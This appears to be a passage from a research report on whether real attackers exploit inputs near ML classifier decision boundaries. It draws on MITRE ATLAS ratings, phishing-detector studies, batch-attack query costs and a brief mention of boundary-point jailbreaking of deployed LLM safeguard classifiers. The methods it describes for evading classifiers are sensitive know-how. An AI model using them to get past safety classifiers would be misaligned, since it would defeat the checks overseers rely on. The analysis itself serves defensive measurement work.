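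The US research organisation MITRE runs ATLAS, a collection of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS had 33 case studies in October 2025, and Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a joint project with companies has contributed more than 20 new ones. ATLAS also rates the evidence for each technique. The rating is "Feasible" if the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "Realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025).

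In its 2026 ATLAS data, MITRE rates changing an input by hand as "Realized", meaning that real use is confirmed. It rates computing the change with an algorithm as only "Demonstrated", whether the attacker has full access to the model, can only query it, or attacks a similar model instead. ATLAS therefore has no confirmed real use of label-only searches such as HopSkipJump. But the ratings don't depend on how close the changed input is to the boundary, and someone who edits an image by hand until the label changes may stop right next to the boundary without knowing it.

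MITRE also cites an attack on a tax authority's facial recognition system that caused losses of more than $77 million. The loss shows that fooling a classifier can be profitable, but not whether the attackers used inputs near the classifier's boundary.

Surveys have the same gap. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people who work with AI in industry and found evidence that attackers had circumvented some of their systems. The questionnaire, printed in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), asks how many circumventions respondents have experienced and which was the most severe. Few respondents would be able to recall how close an input's top two scores were.

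Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, found a "striking absence" of documented cases in which attackers used gradients to cause harm in a deployed system. By their count, more than 7,700 papers citing one early study of adversarial examples concern image classification. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect network intrusions, but it relies on earlier work and so adds little new evidence. A lack of gradient attacks doesn't rule out boundary-point attacks, because searches that use only the classifier's output labels can find boundary points without gradients.

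### The pages a phishing detector was unsure about

A phishing page imitates a real web page, such as a bank's login page, to steal passwords. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples in the logs of a security company's commercial phishing detector. The detector uses several image classifiers to check features such as logos and login forms, gives each page a phishing score, and sends pages with uncertain scores to human analysts.

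The study covered the 40 web domains that phishing campaigns targeted most in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and gave uncertain results for 9,174. Two of the researchers reviewed these uncertain pages until they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples, after about 4,600 pages. The other pages they reviewed contained something new to the detector, such as a company's new logo.

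The 100 pages used simple tactics. The company's name appeared in an altered style on 25 of them, the logo was blurry on 23, and 20 used cropping. The name was missing from 16 and the logo from 13. Many pages combined several tactics. Apruzzese and colleagues consider it unlikely that the attackers computed gradients, but say this is extremely difficult to prove without asking the attacker.

About 2 percent of the reviewed pages therefore looked evasive. If the unreviewed half was similar, there were about 200 such pages in total, or at most about one in 1,000 of all the pages analysed that month.

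This can't be used to count attacks that use boundary points, because the researchers saw only pages the detector was uncertain about. Suppose that 1,000 evasive pages reach a detector, which confidently blocks 300, confidently lets 600 through and is uncertain about 100. A review of the uncertain pages would miss the other 900, including the most successful attacks. It would also make it look as if every evasive page scores near the threshold, when only 10 percent do.

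The study shows that a score near the threshold is a poor sign of an attack, since about 98 percent of the uncertain pages reviewed did not look evasive.

### Later studies of phishing

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, avoided this selection by starting with 451,514 known phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023. They ran published detectors on these pages and, for each of six detectors, examined 1,000 pages it had missed.

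For the four logo-based detectors, between 35 and 76 percent of the missed pages differed visibly from the real website. Some had no logo, different colours or added text. Others had an outdated logo, which may mean only that the attacker used an old template.

Many missed pages also scored close to the threshold. One detector compares whole screenshots and flags a page when its score reaches 0.94. Of the pages it missed, 93.4 percent scored between 0.90 and 0.94, and 64.4 percent scored above 0.93. Ji and colleagues suggest that attackers design pages to score just short of a detector's threshold.

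The scores are weak evidence that attackers tuned their pages to fall just below a detector's threshold. The researchers had retrained the detectors, so attackers can't have tuned their pages to these exact versions. The screenshot detector also flagged about 30 percent of phishing pages and 26 percent of legitimate ones, so it barely told them apart, and legitimate pages may cluster just below 0.94 too. Another detector misses a phishing page only when the page scores below 40, so it is little evidence of tuning that all 633 missed pages in one group scored between 0 and 40.

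Changes that help a phishing page evade a detector can also make it less convincing to people. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), participants recognised 63 percent of evasive phishing pages from the real web and 51 percent of phishing pages without such changes.

### Why attackers may not look for the boundary

Cost is one likely reason. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued that building a tool that produces many varied attacks without an obvious common trace costs more than computing an adversarial example. Berlin also asked why a company should prioritize adversarial examples when more common attacks already get past its detectors.

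Deployed systems also make the boundary hard to find. At Facebook, a spam post has to pass checks for automated behaviour, fake accounts and unusual activity before it reaches the final check, a content classifier. A spammer usually can't tell which check blocked the post, and the check for automated behaviour is designed to stop the rapid, repeated queries that a label-only search needs.

Attackers may also prefer to end up well past the boundary. In a 2021 competition, contestants altered ten phishing pages to fool seven detectors, and an attempt counted only if the detector's phishing probability fell below 0.1. Four teams fooled every detector with every page, using between 320 and 9,982 queries. An attack that uses few queries can still take a lot of human work. The team with the fewest queries needed two people and all 42 days, while a contestant working alone finished in 12 days with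 608 queries.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, a 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that boundary points helped an automated search get past deployed safeguard classifiers, though the search triggered many flags.

### Attackers who choose their inputs

The share of natural inputs near the boundary measures the risk for a random input. It can greatly understate the risk from an attacker who has many possible inputs and needs only a few to work. A spammer with 1,000 pictures advertising the same product can use whichever ones get past the classifier.

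Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are easy to attack. An attacker with 1,000 randomly drawn candidates can expect ten easy ones, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 23,000. If an easy input takes 50 queries and any other takes 1,000, ten successful attacks on randomly chosen candidates take about 9,900 queries on average. An attacker who can identify the easy inputs with one query per candidate needs about 1,500, including the 1,000 used to test the candidates.

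Being able to choose among inputs helps an attacker less when suitable inputs are extremely rare. If one image in 100,000 gets different labels from two software libraries, an attacker with 1,000 images has about a 1 percent chance of having one. Choice also doesn't help someone who needs a particular input to succeed, such as a person trying to pass a face check with their own photograph.

Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) measured how much the number of queries needed to attack an image varies between images in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*. In what they call a batch attack, the attacker tries to make as many adversarial examples as possible from a pool of images with a limited number of queries. Their attacker sees the model's probabilities for all classes and has other networks trained for the same task.

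In one test, the attacker wanted a particular wrong label and started from images already altered to fool the attacker's own networks. On ImageNet, the easiest tenth of the images took 1,522 queries each on average, compared with 14,828 for all images. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 51 and 933. (The paper also mentions a limit of 10,000 queries per ImageNet image, which doesn't fit an average of 14,828, so the ImageNet figures are less certain.)

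These comparisons identify the easiest images in hindsight. A real attacker has to guess which they are, so Suya and colleagues also tried ranking unaltered images by the model's scores. For attacks where any wrong label counts as success, they ranked images by the difference between the log-probabilities of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. For a correctly classified image, this difference equals the score gap, so the attacker starts with the images that have the smallest gap.

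The table shows the total number of queries needed to find a given number of adversarial examples. The CIFAR-10 network had adversarial training, and any wrong label counted as a success. The ImageNet network had ordinary training, and the attacker had to produce a particular label.

| Goal | Best order in hindsight | Ranked by scores | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | 34 | 1,070 | 25,005 |
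| 100 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | 2,002 | 3,502 | 261,883 |
| 1 of 100 ImageNet images | 7,492 | 32,490 | 22,178 |
| 10 of 100 ImageNet images | 114,832 | 257,594 | 421,365 |

On CIFAR-10, ranking the images reduced the number of queries needed for the first ten successes by 96 percent, to 1,070. Nearly all of those queries were used to score the 1,000 images. Adversarial training had made most images require many queries to attack, but an attacker who could choose among them still found ten that required few.

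Ranking was much less useful on ImageNet, where the first success took more queries than it did in random order. Suya and colleagues suspect that the network overfits to natural images, which would make its scores a poor guide to how hard an image is to attack. They got better results by altering every image to fool their own networks and submitting each altered image to the target once. They then ranked the failures by the target's scores and continued attacking them in that order. This took 78,844 queries for ten ImageNet successes, compared with 285,855 in random order.

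An attacker who sees only labels can't rank images by the target's scores and would have to use rankings from other networks, which are less reliable. Suya and colleagues expect their approach to help label-only attacks as well, but did not test this.

### What a count would need

To count real attacks that use boundary points, researchers would need the classifier's scores from the time of each attack. Rerunning old inputs on a newer model isn't enough, because retraining moves the boundary. To measure boundary distances as well as score gaps, they would also need to keep the inputs and the model.

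They would also need a set of known attacks found without using those scores, for example through victim reports. Otherwise the count would have the same bias as the review of uncertain phishing pages.

The third requirement is a comparison with ordinary traffic. Suppose 50 of 1,000 known attacks, or 5 percent, have a score gap below a small threshold. If 5 percent of ordinary inputs do too, there is no sign that attackers favour the boundary. If only 2 percent of ordinary inputs do, attacks are 2.5 times as likely to be near the boundary. That difference would be too large to attribute to chance, because the 95 percent interval for the attacks, 3.8 to 6.5 percent, lies entirely above 2 percent.

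Even then, few inputs near the boundary would be attacks. If the same service received 10 million ordinary inputs, 200,000 of them would have a gap as small as that of the 50 attacks. A company that treated every such input as an attack would be wrong about 4,000 times for each attack it caught.

Researchers who examined only final inputs would also miss some uses of boundary points. An attacker can follow the boundary for thousands of queries and then submit an input well beyond it, so researchers would need each user's sequence of queries. Long runs of nearly identical inputs whose labels keep switching would suggest a label-only search. But an attacker with a copy of the model could do the whole search offline, and the company's logs would then contain only the final input.
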